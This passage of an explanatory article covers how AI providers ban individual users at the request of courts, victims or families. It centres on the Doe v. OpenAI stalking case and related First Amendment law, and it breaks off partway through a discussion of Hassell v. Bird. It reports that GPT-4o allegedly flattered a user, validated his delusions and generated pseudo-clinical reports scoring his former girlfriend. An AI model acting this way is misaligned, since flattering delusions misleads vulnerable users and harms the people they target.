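# Banning individual people from AI systems at the request of courts, victims or families

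## What is a ban on one person, and who asks for one?

A ban on one person is a decision by the company that runs an AI system (the provider) to refuse service to a particular individual, whichever account that person uses. Providers routinely close accounts when their own monitoring finds a breach of the rules, but the demand to exclude someone can also come from outside. A woman might tell a provider that her former partner uses its chatbot to harass her, a judge might order a ban, or a father might report that his adult son has stopped sleeping and now trusts only the chatbot. The provider then has to decide whether to exclude a person it knows only through their chats, when whoever says that person is dangerous may be wrong.

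A demand from a court, victim or relative to ban someone from an AI system is a third-party request, and whoever makes it is the requester. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an order to stop the man she accuses of stalking her from using ChatGPT, the company's chatbot.

### Refusals, suspensions and bans

The mildest thing a provider can do about a dangerous user is to have the model refuse a request. The user keeps the account and can immediately ask something else. A refusal is a judgement about the request and implies very little about the person who typed it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still answering factual or historical questions about it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also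 runs safeguards that block some outputs in real time, and its *Usage Policy* states that running into a block is not in itself a violation.

An account suspension closes one account, temporarily or permanently, but does not necessarily stop the owner from opening another with a new email address.

A person-level ban is meant to cover every account a person has or may open with the provider. Anthropic's rules forbid getting round a ban by creating a new account, using an existing one, or giving access to someone the company has banned, so a housemate who lends a banned person a login also breaks the rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five had rules against abuse of the platform, and those rules often covered getting round bans. Such a rule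 is harder to enforce than to write, because the provider has to recognise the same person behind a new account.

The widest measure would be a ban across several providers, which would require a shared list of names and a duty on every company to check it. The enforcement rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only each company's own services, so a person banned by one can immediately sign up with another.

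Requesters sometimes ask for measures that a provider has not offered. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) sought a person-level ban that would bar the man from his ChatGPT account and every other OpenAI product, and require the company to ensure that he had opened no new accounts. OpenAI's lawyers had by then offered to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones. Doe's lawyers also wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to regain access, to warn other potential victims and the police, and to hand over his chat logs. A provider can grant or refuse these requests for information independently of a ban.

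### How a provider ordinarily closes an account

OpenAI published its account of the normal procedure on April 28, 2026. First, automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When one of these tools flags a conversation or an account, a trained employee reviews the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because software can pick up a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it.

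The reviewer can dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. That "may include" disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts, and watching for new ones. Searching for linked accounts turns an account suspension into something like a ban on the person, but under OpenAI's wording the search is optional. The user can then appeal to OpenAI, which reviews its own decision.

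Users can also lose access in other ways. According to an OpenAI help page, some violations bring a warning first, the company may temporarily suspend an account when it suspects a break-in, and a user who fails to complete a required identity check can lose access. From the outside, the login simply stops working in all these cases, but only some of them reflect a view that the user is dangerous.

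Telling the police is a separate decision with a higher threshold. OpenAI refers a case when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The gap between the two thresholds became notorious after the shootings at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) recounts in the column *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI had closed the attacker's account eight months before the shootings over activity related to gun violence, but had judged that the chats did not meet its standard for calling the police.

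Anthropic and Google enforce their rules in broadly similar ways, but Anthropic has a wider range of penalties. It may warn a user, slow down or limit access, suspend it, or end it. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and can usually download their data from the same screen. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* combines automated detection with human review and promises to notify the user once the company confirms a violation. After repeated violations, Google may end the user's access to its AI products or restrict their whole Google account. Restricting the whole account is a much more severe penalty, since it may also hold the user's email, photographs and documents.

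OpenAI says that most of its enforcement happens "directly between OpenAI and the user". The company has the user's chats, and its rules concern what the user did with the product. The help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic list reasons for closing an account, but a request from a third party is not one of them.

### What an outside request adds

The first addition is evidence that the provider could not have found for itself. Edelson PC relied on voicemails, text messages, an arrest on four felony counts, a warrant for harassment and stalking, and an emergency protective order. A provider's classifiers see none of that. They see a man asking for help with a document, and a document that reads like a psychological assessment may look harmless until one learns that he sent dozens of them to his former girlfriend's family and clients. (These are Doe's allegations, and the man has not answered them.)

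The requester usually cannot see the chats, so each side has only part of the record, and fragments are easy to misread. Doe's lawyers cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes from the exhibits that the man had theories about sleep apnea. It suggests that the title probably refers to the idea that sleep apnea in a pregnant woman deprives the fetus of oxygen, though this is a guess by the post's own account. A frightened person, or a lawyer with a client to protect, will tend to assume the darker meaning, but a provider that can open the conversation can check.

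Some requests will be malicious. An abusive man could report the partner who left him, and a business owner could try to get a competitor cut off from a tool she uses every day. Providers already expect some bad-faith reports. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic reserves the right to stop processing notices from users who often submit plainly unfounded ones. That works against habitual complainers but would do little against a single well-prepared lie about one person. The channel is also designed for reports about shared conversations, websites and Claude's outputs, and it includes no procedure for asking Anthropic to exclude a named user.

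The user may not know that anyone has asked the provider to ban him. If the provider acts on his chats, he at least knows what he typed, but if it acts on a letter from a former partner, he may not know what the letter says or even that it exists.

The contracts leave a provider free to act on such a letter. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to end a subscription for any reason, with a partial refund if the user has broken no rule. The French version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2024) addresses the requester's concern more directly. It permits suspension where there are "objective and concrete reasons" to believe that a user's conduct harms a third party, and it lists harassment as an example. On its face, that clause also covers conduct outside Google's products, so it could apply to a stalker whose prompts look innocent. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks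 companies' terms, shows that the version dated July 30, 2026 still includes the language about harm to third parties.

### Courts, victims and families

A victim knows about the messages, the threats and the man outside her office. She often knows his name, his habits and his history with the police, but she does not know what he asks the chatbot or whether he still uses it. She has no authority over him or the provider, but she can complain to the provider and, if that fails, go to court.

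Relatives tend to know the user better but know less about any particular threat. They may have watched an illness develop over years, and may want to protect the user from himself as much as to protect anyone else. Their authority depends largely on the user's age. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and adjust its settings. Parents cannot read the conversations, though the company may alert them in rare cases when its reviewers see signs of acute distress. For adults, OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature in April 2026, which lets a user choose someone to be notified when the user may need support. Neither arrangement gives a mother any say in whether her forty-year-old son can use ChatGPT.

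A court acts only when somebody brings a case, and it relies on the parties for evidence. The person bringing the case will often be a victim or a relative whom the provider has already disappointed. A court's advantages are that it can require sworn statements, let the other side challenge them, order a company to produce the chats, and enforce its decision. Google's terms list a court order as a ground for suspension. Anthropic reserves the right to comply with "requests or requirements" from courts, governments and the police, which is broader because a request need not be binding.

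One person can hold several of these positions at once. In November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* reports that the marriage was heading for divorce, and that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police. Gates is an alleged victim, a close relative, and the opposing party in a marital breakdown. The first two roles are reasons to listen to someone in that position, but the third is a reason to check the accusation, whether or not it turns out to be true.

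### Orders against the user and orders against the provider

A court that wants to keep someone off a chatbot can order the user to stay away or order the provider to block him. An order against the user works like a protective order, which forbids a named person to contact or approach another, and he can be punished if he disobeys. He knows about the order and can contest it, but it works only as far as he obeys or fears the penalty. An order against the provider depends much less on his willingness to comply and heavily on the provider's ability to recognise him. Doe's lawyers gave OpenAI the man's identity so that it could recognise him.

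The drawback of the second route is that the person who loses access may not be a party to the case. The man in Doe's suit was not, and The Volokh Conspiracy objects that he had no chance to assert his own right to free speech. OpenAI's lawyers raised the point at the hearing, but a company defending itself against a lawsuit is an unreliable advocate for a customer it has already suspended.

Most of the legal terms in this area describe how early a court acts and whom it has heard. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. A court grants a preliminary injunction after both sides have argued, and it lasts while the lawsuit continues, which can take years. In Doe's case, a temporary restraining order kept the account locked from April 13 until May 6. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)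 reported that the court was due to decide on a preliminary injunction that day.

An ex parte application asks a judge to act urgently, without a full hearing and often without hearing everyone affected. California requires the applicant to support it with a sworn statement, based on personal knowledge, that shows irreparable harm, immediate danger or another statutory ground. The other side can still take part, although the Latin means "from one side". Doe's lawyers gave OpenAI four days' notice, and OpenAI's lawyers came to the hearing.

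According to the case law set out by Edelson PC, a California judge deciding whether to grant a restraining order or a preliminary injunction weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and how the harm she would suffer without the order compares with the harm the defendant would suffer under it. The stronger her showing on one, the less she needs on the other. The test fits a dispute between two parties, but a ban also affects a third, the user. When the defendant is the provider, the judge weighs the harm to the provider. Doe's lawyers could therefore argue that closing one account does OpenAI no harm, which is more or less true but leaves out the harm to the man who loses it. The bond has the same gap, because the money an applicant normally puts up in case the order turns out to be wrong compensates the party under the order, here OpenAI, and not the customer who lost the service.

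An excluded person would want due process: notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and a decision by someone neutral. Constitutions require this of governments, but private companies can choose how much of it to adopt, and they differ. Google commits to giving advance notice where reasonably possible, explaining its reasons and letting the user respond, including when it acts on a report of abuse. It makes an exception where notice could cause harm, which would cover many stalking complaints, since an honest explanation would tell the accused stalker who had reported him. Anthropic may suspend users without notice if it believes they have broken its terms. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all accept appeals, but the appeal goes to the same company that closed the account.

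## What happened in Doe v. OpenAI?

Nearly everything public about *Doe v. OpenAI* comes from Doe's side. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, had no access to the man's chats when they wrote the *Complaint* (2026) that opened the case. They relied on the ChatGPT-generated reports he sent her, his own descriptions of his conversations, changes in his behaviour, and his emails with OpenAI, which Doe has only because he kept blind-copying her. The complaint is fairly good evidence where it quotes one of these documents. Its claims about what happened inside ChatGPT or OpenAI are mostly inference, and OpenAI did not answer most of them in its short public statements in April 2026.

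### The man and the reports

The man is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. Edelson PC alleges that he came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea after months of heavy use of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The model's responses allegedly praised the discovery and treated helicopters near his home as a sign of surveillance.

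In July 2025 Doe, his former girlfriend, urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and to see a mental health professional. He replied by email that he had never met anyone qualified to assess him, and that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity". Doe's lawyers cite this email to show that he trusted the chatbot more than any person. But he also wrote that ChatGPT used to call him "metabolically broken", and that its answers had changed after thousands of hours of his input. He may therefore have already held the theory and kept pressing it until ChatGPT agreed. That would still be a serious failure in the model, though a different one from introducing the idea.

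He also used GPT-4o to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports on Doe. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Several used an invented citation style that alluded to the American Psychological Association. He allegedly sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. They are the strongest part of Doe's evidence, because she has copies and anyone can tell they are about her without seeing the chat logs.

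### A ban that lasted one day

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI emailed the man to say that it had found activity in his account that fell under "Mass Casualty Weapons" and was deactivating his access immediately. He appealed, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, upheld its decision and would consider no more appeals. On August 29 it wrote again to say that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised for the inconvenience, and restored his access. In the emails that Edelson PC quotes, OpenAI does not explain what set off the flag or why it changed its mind.

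Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI reversed the deactivation but never withdrew its finding about weapons. This argument seems strained, since the finding was the only reason OpenAI had given for the deactivation. The company's reversal is harder to excuse, because it came within a day of a conclusion OpenAI had described as careful and final.

According to the complaint, a person on OpenAI's safety team made the second decision after reviewing an account that contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Nathan Mubasher, a business and health care lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, called this "an institutional decision made by a human being with full information" and thought it much harder to defend than the AI's behaviour.

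The dates do not support the "full information" claim. Doe's evidence for the two conversation titles is a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored his account. Elsewhere in the complaint, her lawyers treat the same titles as signs that he got worse after the reinstatement. The conversations may have existed in August, but the screenshot cannot show that.

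It is also unclear what the titles mean. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the posts on the case at The Volokh Conspiracy, guessed that the second was about sleep apnea. The complaint includes a list of research files, which the man emailed to OpenAI after his reinstatement, that strongly supports this guess. One file is called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", and another analyses a claim of "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night". Someone who believed that figure might well ask a chatbot to calculate it. "Violence list expansion" has no such obvious explanation, but the title alone does not show what was on the list or why he wanted to expand it.

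The files might explain the original flag. One covers "Aerosol Mechanics" and "Airway Biology", and a classifier for chemical or biological weapons could plausibly have flagged the man by mistake because he wrote obsessively about breathing, aerosols and suffocation. This is speculation. OpenAI may have been right the first time, and only the chats could settle the question.

After getting his account back, he demanded money and the return of his Pro subscription. In one email to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team, he linked to a report that scored Doe under her full name, which he called "AI scientific research". The team answered on August 31 with advice about logging in to the correct account and an offer to look at a screen recording. He replied that the matter was one of "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI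 opened the link. If someone did, the company had his target's name more than ten weeks before she complained.

### Doe asks for a permanent ban

On November 13, 2025, the man sent OpenAI an email with the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" and again secretly copied Doe. He claimed to have uncovered a century of wrongdoing in the medical literature. Later that day, Doe forwarded the email to the same two OpenAI addresses with her own notice. She gave his name and email address, identified him as her ex-boyfriend and stalker, and wrote that he had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months. She described one report that scored her "31.2 out of 120" and that he had sent to her relatives, friends, managers and others.

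Doe said that the tool let him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and that the documents' authoritative look fed his delusions and made him less predictable. She asked OpenAI to ban his account permanently and offered to send more documents immediately.

OpenAI replied the next day from its general support address, in a message signed only "Jomar". The message called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and assured her that OpenAI was reviewing the information. She heard nothing more. Edelson PC writes in the emergency application that OpenAI "took no action she could see". OpenAI may have reviewed the report privately, but according to the lawyers the account stayed active and unrestricted until they intervened the following April.

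OpenAI could have assessed her notice without predicting violence, because its rules already prohibited harassment, defamation and the scoring of people by their personal traits, and staff could have compared the reports she described with the man's account. She did not mention the alarming conversation titles because she had not noticed them in the screenshot. The worst messages also came later, so OpenAI's silence in November looks worse now than it would have then.

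On December 30 he left a voicemail "checking to see if you're alive", and the next day he left another, warning that she might not walk away "with your legs intact". He then had ChatGPT convert a sentence into Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and sent the result to Doe and her family with instructions to decode it. The decoded message said that Doe had disappeared and that he had "no evidence she was alive today". Doe's lawyers call it a death threat. The wording is ambiguous on its own, but her family had every reason to find it frightening hours after the voicemail about her legs. He asked ChatGPT only to encode the sentence, so it may have had none of that context. On January 6, 2026, he texted Doe, "Who is going to kill you?"

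### Arrest and release

Police arrested him later in January, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A separate warrant was for misdemeanour electronic harassment and stalking. Edelson PC argues that the arrest showed OpenAI's original decision to ban him was right. The arrest makes Doe's fear more reasonable, but it cannot show what the August chats contained, and the filings do not connect the bomb threats to anything he typed into ChatGPT.

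The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial, which means roughly that his mental state kept him from following the case or helping in his defence, and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there from the county jail, and on April 8 the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release because of a constitutional violation connected with the transfer. No court had decided whether he was guilty, and his release was not evidence that he had recovered.

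### Five days in April

On the day of the release order, Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers with most of the demands they would soon put to the court. On April 9 they filed the lawsuit and gave notice of the emergency application.

The parties disagree about when OpenAI suspended the user. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI said it did so on April 8, the day it was "first informed" of the matter. Doe's lawyers alleged in the complaint, filed on April 9, that OpenAI had still not suspended him, and they wrote in their application that it agreed to do so only after hearing of the motion that day. On April 10, a spokesperson confirmed that the company had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", in a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

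The one-day difference matters little. Read literally, though, "first informed" is hard to reconcile with the support team's own email, which answered a message Doe had sent OpenAI in November. The company may have meant that it first learned of his release, or of the lawyers' demand, on April 8.

J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of Doe's lawyers, said that the man had threatened her again since leaving custody. Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that Wade-Scott told a San Francisco newspaper OpenAI could provide information about the man's "location and plans."

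### What Doe asked for and what she got

The application contained five requests. Judge Harold Kahn ruled on it on April 13, at a hearing in which the man did not participate. The last column of the table is based on short reports from Bloomberg Government and The Volokh Conspiracy, which may omit details of the order.

| Doe's request | OpenAI's offer before the hearing | Judge Kahn's order |
|---|---|---|
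| Deny him his account and all other OpenAI products | Suspension "pending a full review" | Accounts to stay suspended until the hearing on May 6 |
| Ensure that he has opened no new accounts | Some unspecified steps to prevent new ones | No separate order reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to access ChatGPT | No commitment | None reported |
| Warn other potential victims and the police of threats | No commitment | None reported |
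| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | No commitment to hand them over | Copies of the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17 |

OpenAI had already met Doe's first request, but it opposed a court order requiring it to keep doing so. Its lawyers argued that blocking the man from ChatGPT for every purpose would violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) had pointed out before the hearing that Doe's lawyers had not discussed this issue. Without an order, OpenAI could lift a suspension whenever it liked, as it had in August, but after April 13 it could not do so for just over three weeks.

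Jay Edelson, another of Doe's lawyers, said afterwards that a judge had done in "less than one business day" what OpenAI had refused to do for months. That is fair about the months after November, but by the time of the hearing the account had been closed for at least three days, though OpenAI had not offered the chat logs.

Doe's lawyers told the court that the chat logs were critical to learning what the man was planning, so that Doe could protect herself, seek a further protective order, and take evidence to the police. They also needed the logs, along with OpenAI's internal messages about the weapons flag and its records of Doe's notice, to prove that the company had been negligent.

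The second purpose is much more plausible. The man had been in custody from January until April 8, and OpenAI suspended him that day or the next, so the logs could contain almost nothing written after his release. They were therefore unlikely to show where he was or what he now intended. But they might reveal old plans and the names of other people he had fixated on, whom Doe's lawyers could then warn directly.

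Notice of attempted logins would have given Doe more current information. She could have learned that the user was active again, and perhaps trying to get around the suspension. But OpenAI would have had to report a customer's activity to a private person indefinitely, and a failed login is weak evidence of danger. Neither report of the hearing indicates what Kahn thought of this request.

The proposed duty to warn was broader still, covering threats to the public at large and anyone named in the logs if OpenAI had "any reason to believe" that the man posed a threat to them. Doe's lawyers argued that OpenAI had already promised such warnings in a letter to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge shootings. The passages they quoted concern stronger procedures for referring cases to the police and contain no promise to contact potential victims directly.

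The man had more at stake in the order about the logs than in the three weeks without ChatGPT. He could regain an account later, but once Doe's lawyers had read thousands of hours of his private conversations, the loss of privacy would be permanent. Even if someone had invited him to object, he might have needed a representative, because a court had recently found him unfit to stand trial in his criminal case.

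### The case for negligence

The complaint contains six claims, including defective product design, failure to warn, and negligent entrustment (giving something to a person one should know is likely to use it dangerously). Doe's lawyers relied only on ordinary negligence for the emergency order. In California, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury caused by the breach, and actual damage.

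The duty is the difficult step because the man, not OpenAI, sent the reports and made the threats. Edelson PC cites a California Supreme Court decision under which ordinary care includes not exposing someone to an unreasonable risk from the foreseeable conduct of a third person. The firm then alleges that OpenAI breached this duty by designing GPT-4o to validate delusions and prolong dangerous conversations, by failing to warn Doe or anyone else about a user it had flagged, and by restoring his access and then ignoring her notice.

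OpenAI's own actions and statements give some support to the argument that the harm was foreseeable. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, and acknowledged that August that the model "fell short" in recognising signs of delusion.

Only the third alleged breach, giving a dangerous person access again and not removing it, directly supports a ban. The natural remedy for a faulty design is a better design, and the natural remedy for a failure to warn is a warning. OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, while the man was in custody, so he would have returned to a different model. This weakens the lawyers' claim that his earlier spiral was certain to resume.

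In *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh doubted that most of the claims would succeed. He noted that Doe's injuries, though serious, appeared to be emotional, and that negligence and product liability claims usually require physical harm. Courts have also tended to reject negligence claims over the content of speech, such as films and songs that allegedly inspired violence. He thought defamation, which Doe's lawyers had not claimed, might fit the facts better, because ChatGPT produced damaging statements about a real woman and OpenAI could perhaps have foreseen that the user would pass them on. Volokh's objections are strongest against the design theory. The complaint about reopening the user's account is less obviously about speech, but it faces the same problem with physical injury.

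At the emergency stage, Doe did not have to prove any of this. Her lawyers argued that she needed only a reasonable probability of winning, and that a court may act before threatened harm occurs. They also cited authority that a judge must grant a preliminary injunction if refusing it would greatly harm the plaintiff and granting it would do little harm to the defendant. They weighed months of harassment, panic attacks, and the fact that Doe had twice considered suicide against the burden on OpenAI, which they described as "the click of a button".

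OpenAI's voluntary suspension affected both sides of this balance, showing that the order would barely burden the company but also leaving Doe with less to lose if the judge refused, since the man was already locked out. Her lawyers responded that in August OpenAI had called a ban final and lifted it the next day. That is a good reason to distrust a promise to suspend someone "pending a full review". The reports of the hearing do not give Kahn's reasons. He may have thought Doe was likely to win, or he may just have seen little harm in keeping the account closed for three weeks.

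### After May 6

No published report appears to cover the hearing set for May 6, 2026, or any later ruling on the man's access. Kahn may have granted or refused a preliminary injunction, the parties may have agreed on terms, or the court may have postponed the decision. The court's docket should show which of these happened.

The lawyers raised a long-term ban on this man in the emergency application, where they wrote that they hoped to show his account "must be permanently shut down". But the complaint's list of final remedies does not mention him. It asks for damages and for general changes at OpenAI, including prompt review of credible stalking reports, documented reasons for overturning a safety flag, and independent monitoring.

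Doe's case may since have been grouped with other lawsuits over GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* describes the coordination of several California suits before the San Francisco court, so that one court can handle their pretrial stages together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the coordination order, names Fox, Shamblin, Madden, Brooks and Lacey among the plaintiffs. Doe's suit is an obvious candidate because it challenges the same model in the same court, but it is unclear whether it has joined them. Coordination would suit the arguments about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, but it would help less in deciding whether one man may log in, which depends on his chats, his health and his conduct since April.

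## Can a court make a provider exclude someone?

A US court can order a company to stop serving a particular person, but the First Amendment limits when it can do so. The amendment protects speech from the government, and a judge's order counts as government action even when a private person asked for it. In the Doe case, OpenAI's lawyers based their free speech argument on a Supreme Court decision about a sex offender who used Facebook.

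### A social media ban that went too far

*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) concerned a state law that made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that they knew were open to children. Lester Packingham had pleaded guilty in 2002, as a 21-year-old student, to a sexual offence against a 13-year-old girl. Eight years later he thanked God on Facebook for the dismissal of a traffic ticket. A police officer saw the post, and a jury convicted him under the law, though nobody alleged that he had contacted a child online.

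All eight justices who took part found the law unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion applied the test for laws that restrict speech without singling out a topic or opinion. Such a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than that interest requires. Protecting children was important enough, but a blanket ban also cut people off from news, job advertisements and political argument. Kennedy wrote that a state could pass narrower laws, such as one against contacting a child online. He was also troubled that the ban applied to people who had finished their sentences.

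OpenAI's lawyers compared the order in Doe's case to this ban, according to an assistant's notes of the hearing published on The Volokh Conspiracy. The lawyers have a point, since the order also stopped the man from asking the chatbot about his taxes. But Judge Kahn's order was narrower. It followed allegations that one man had misused this particular product, and it left him free to use every other website and chatbot. North Carolina's law covered much of the social internet and applied to about 20,000 people, regardless of what they had done online.

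Packingham's case is therefore a better argument for a narrower order than for no order. A judge could, for instance, order OpenAI to stop the man from producing anything about Doe. He could still use ChatGPT for other things, but OpenAI would have to monitor everything he typed, and he could get round a filter on her name by writing "my ex". A complete ban would require less monitoring, though it would restrict more of his speech.

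### When the state acts through a company

North Carolina prosecuted Packingham himself, but the order in Doe's case binds only OpenAI, and the man breaks no law by trying to log in. Two other Supreme Court cases show why the First Amendment still applies.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices thanked them in advance for cooperating and mentioned that the commission could recommend prosecution. Police then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, although the commission had never formally banned anything.

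*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to financial companies. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it as a customer because of its support for gun rights. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not coerce it in order to punish or suppress someone else's views.

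These cases show that the state cannot avoid the First Amendment by acting through an intermediary, but they do not show that the order in Doe's case was unlawful. Vullo allegedly targeted a viewpoint, while Doe did not object to her former partner's opinions on sleep apnea. The Rhode Island commission acted without a court, and the justices objected partly because no judge promptly reviewed its decisions. A judge's order, issued after hearing at least two sides, provides some of the protection that the booksellers lacked.

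*Bantam Books* may also help the excluded person get his case heard. The commission wrote to distributors, but the Supreme Court let the publishers sue. A user who loses ChatGPT because of an order against OpenAI could similarly argue that the order restricts his own speech and that he is entitled to challenge it.

If OpenAI closes the account of its own accord, he has no such argument. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the First Amendment does not stop a private company from cutting someone off. It is slightly odd that a judge needs a constitutional justification for a three-week ban when a company can impose a permanent one for almost any reason its contract allows. The usual defence is that a company has far less power over people than a government does, and that its customers can go elsewhere.

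This freedom depends on the choice being the company's own. A police officer can ask OpenAI to look at an account, but an officer who threatens to investigate the company unless it closes the account is doing roughly what Vullo allegedly did. The user may struggle to prove that this happened. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue, mainly because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm.

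### Volokh's objection

Eugene Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, objects mostly to the procedure. He accepts that an emergency order of this kind may sometimes be justifiable, but he criticizes Judge Kahn for restricting a man's access to a tool for speech in a lawsuit the man was not a party to, apparently without discussing the man's rights. Volokh also asks whether a court could order Google to close someone's Gmail account because he had used it for crime.

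The First Amendment does not protect true threats, and nobody has a right to use ChatGPT to stalk a former partner. But no court had found that the man did so, or convicted him of any of the felonies he was accused of. California courts are wary of restricting speech before a trial. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the state's Supreme Court let a judge forbid a woman from repeating certain claims about a neighbouring bar because a trial had already established that they were defamatory.

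Even proof of the threats would directly justify only a ban on making more of them. Doe could respond that courts routinely go further to protect victims. A protective order usually forbids a stalker to send even a polite letter. The comparison is only partly apt, because any letter from him may frighten her, while asking the chatbot about his taxes does her no harm. To justify a complete ban, she would need to show that ordinary conversations with the chatbot also fed his delusions and made him more dangerous. Her lawyers did allege this, but OpenAI had already retired the model they blamed.

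The commitment order is a weaker reply than it first appears. Volokh accepts that when the state jails or commits someone, it can restrict his speech as part of restricting his liberty, but he doubts that a different court can do so in a civil case without hearing the person. The criminal court had also ordered the man's release by April 13, and its earlier finding of incompetence did not address whether he could safely use a chatbot. Volokh would find an emergency order easier to defend if some court had found both that the person had committed a crime and that he was seriously unwell. Here, no court had found that the man committed a crime, and the finding of incompetence was only something like a finding that he was seriously unwell.

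The order's short duration does little to excuse a failure to tell the person. Three weeks without ChatGPT is a modest loss, and a short ban does less harm if the judge is wrong, but the Supreme Court has required notice even for brief restrictions. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), a Maryland judge had banned a white supremacist group from holding rallies for ten days without telling the group about the hearing. The Supreme Court set the order aside because nobody had tried to give notice or shown that it was impossible.

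Giving the man notice would have been easy in Doe's case, since both sides had his email address. It is unclear whether anyone emailed him. A victim may reasonably fear that notice will provoke her stalker, but this man would find out anyway as soon as he tried to log in.

### Is using a chatbot a form of speech?

If using ChatGPT is not speech, most of Volokh's objection no longer applies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A language model has no opinions to express in the ordinary sense, and the company usually does not see the words before the user does.

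That doubt concerns only the output, and the user also does things that look like speech. He writes prompts and reads the answers, and US law has long recognised a right to receive information and ideas. He can also turn the answers into an essay or a complaint to his senator. This man supposedly turned them into 215 scientific papers. The judge in Florida let the chatbot company rely on its users' right to receive speech, though she left open whether the chatbot's output was speech.

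The Sixth Circuit's *Doe v. Burlew* (2026), an unrelated appeal about sex offenders in Kentucky, contains useful arguments for both sides. The court noted that *Packingham* rested partly on people's ability to obtain information, but also that creating or controlling a social media account is conduct that may or may not lead to protected speech. The same is true of a ChatGPT account. Drafting a pamphlet with the chatbot's help is probably an exercise of a fundamental freedom in a way that adding up a column of figures is not. A complete ban stops both, so a judge should treat it as a restriction on speech even if much of the activity is not speech.

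A Gmail account mainly carries messages that a harasser wrote himself, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports on Doe and encouraged the man who sent them. A judge could reasonably consider ChatGPT more responsible for the harm. But the difference is one of degree, especially now that email programs also offer to write messages, and the court would still need to hear the user.

### The person missing from the courtroom

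California's Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). Dawn Hassell, a San Francisco lawyer, sued a former client, Ava Bird, over hostile reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses. Bird did not respond, so Hassell won by default. The trial judge awarded her more than $500,000 and ordered both Bird and Yelp to remove the reviews, although Hassell had chosen not to sue Yelp.

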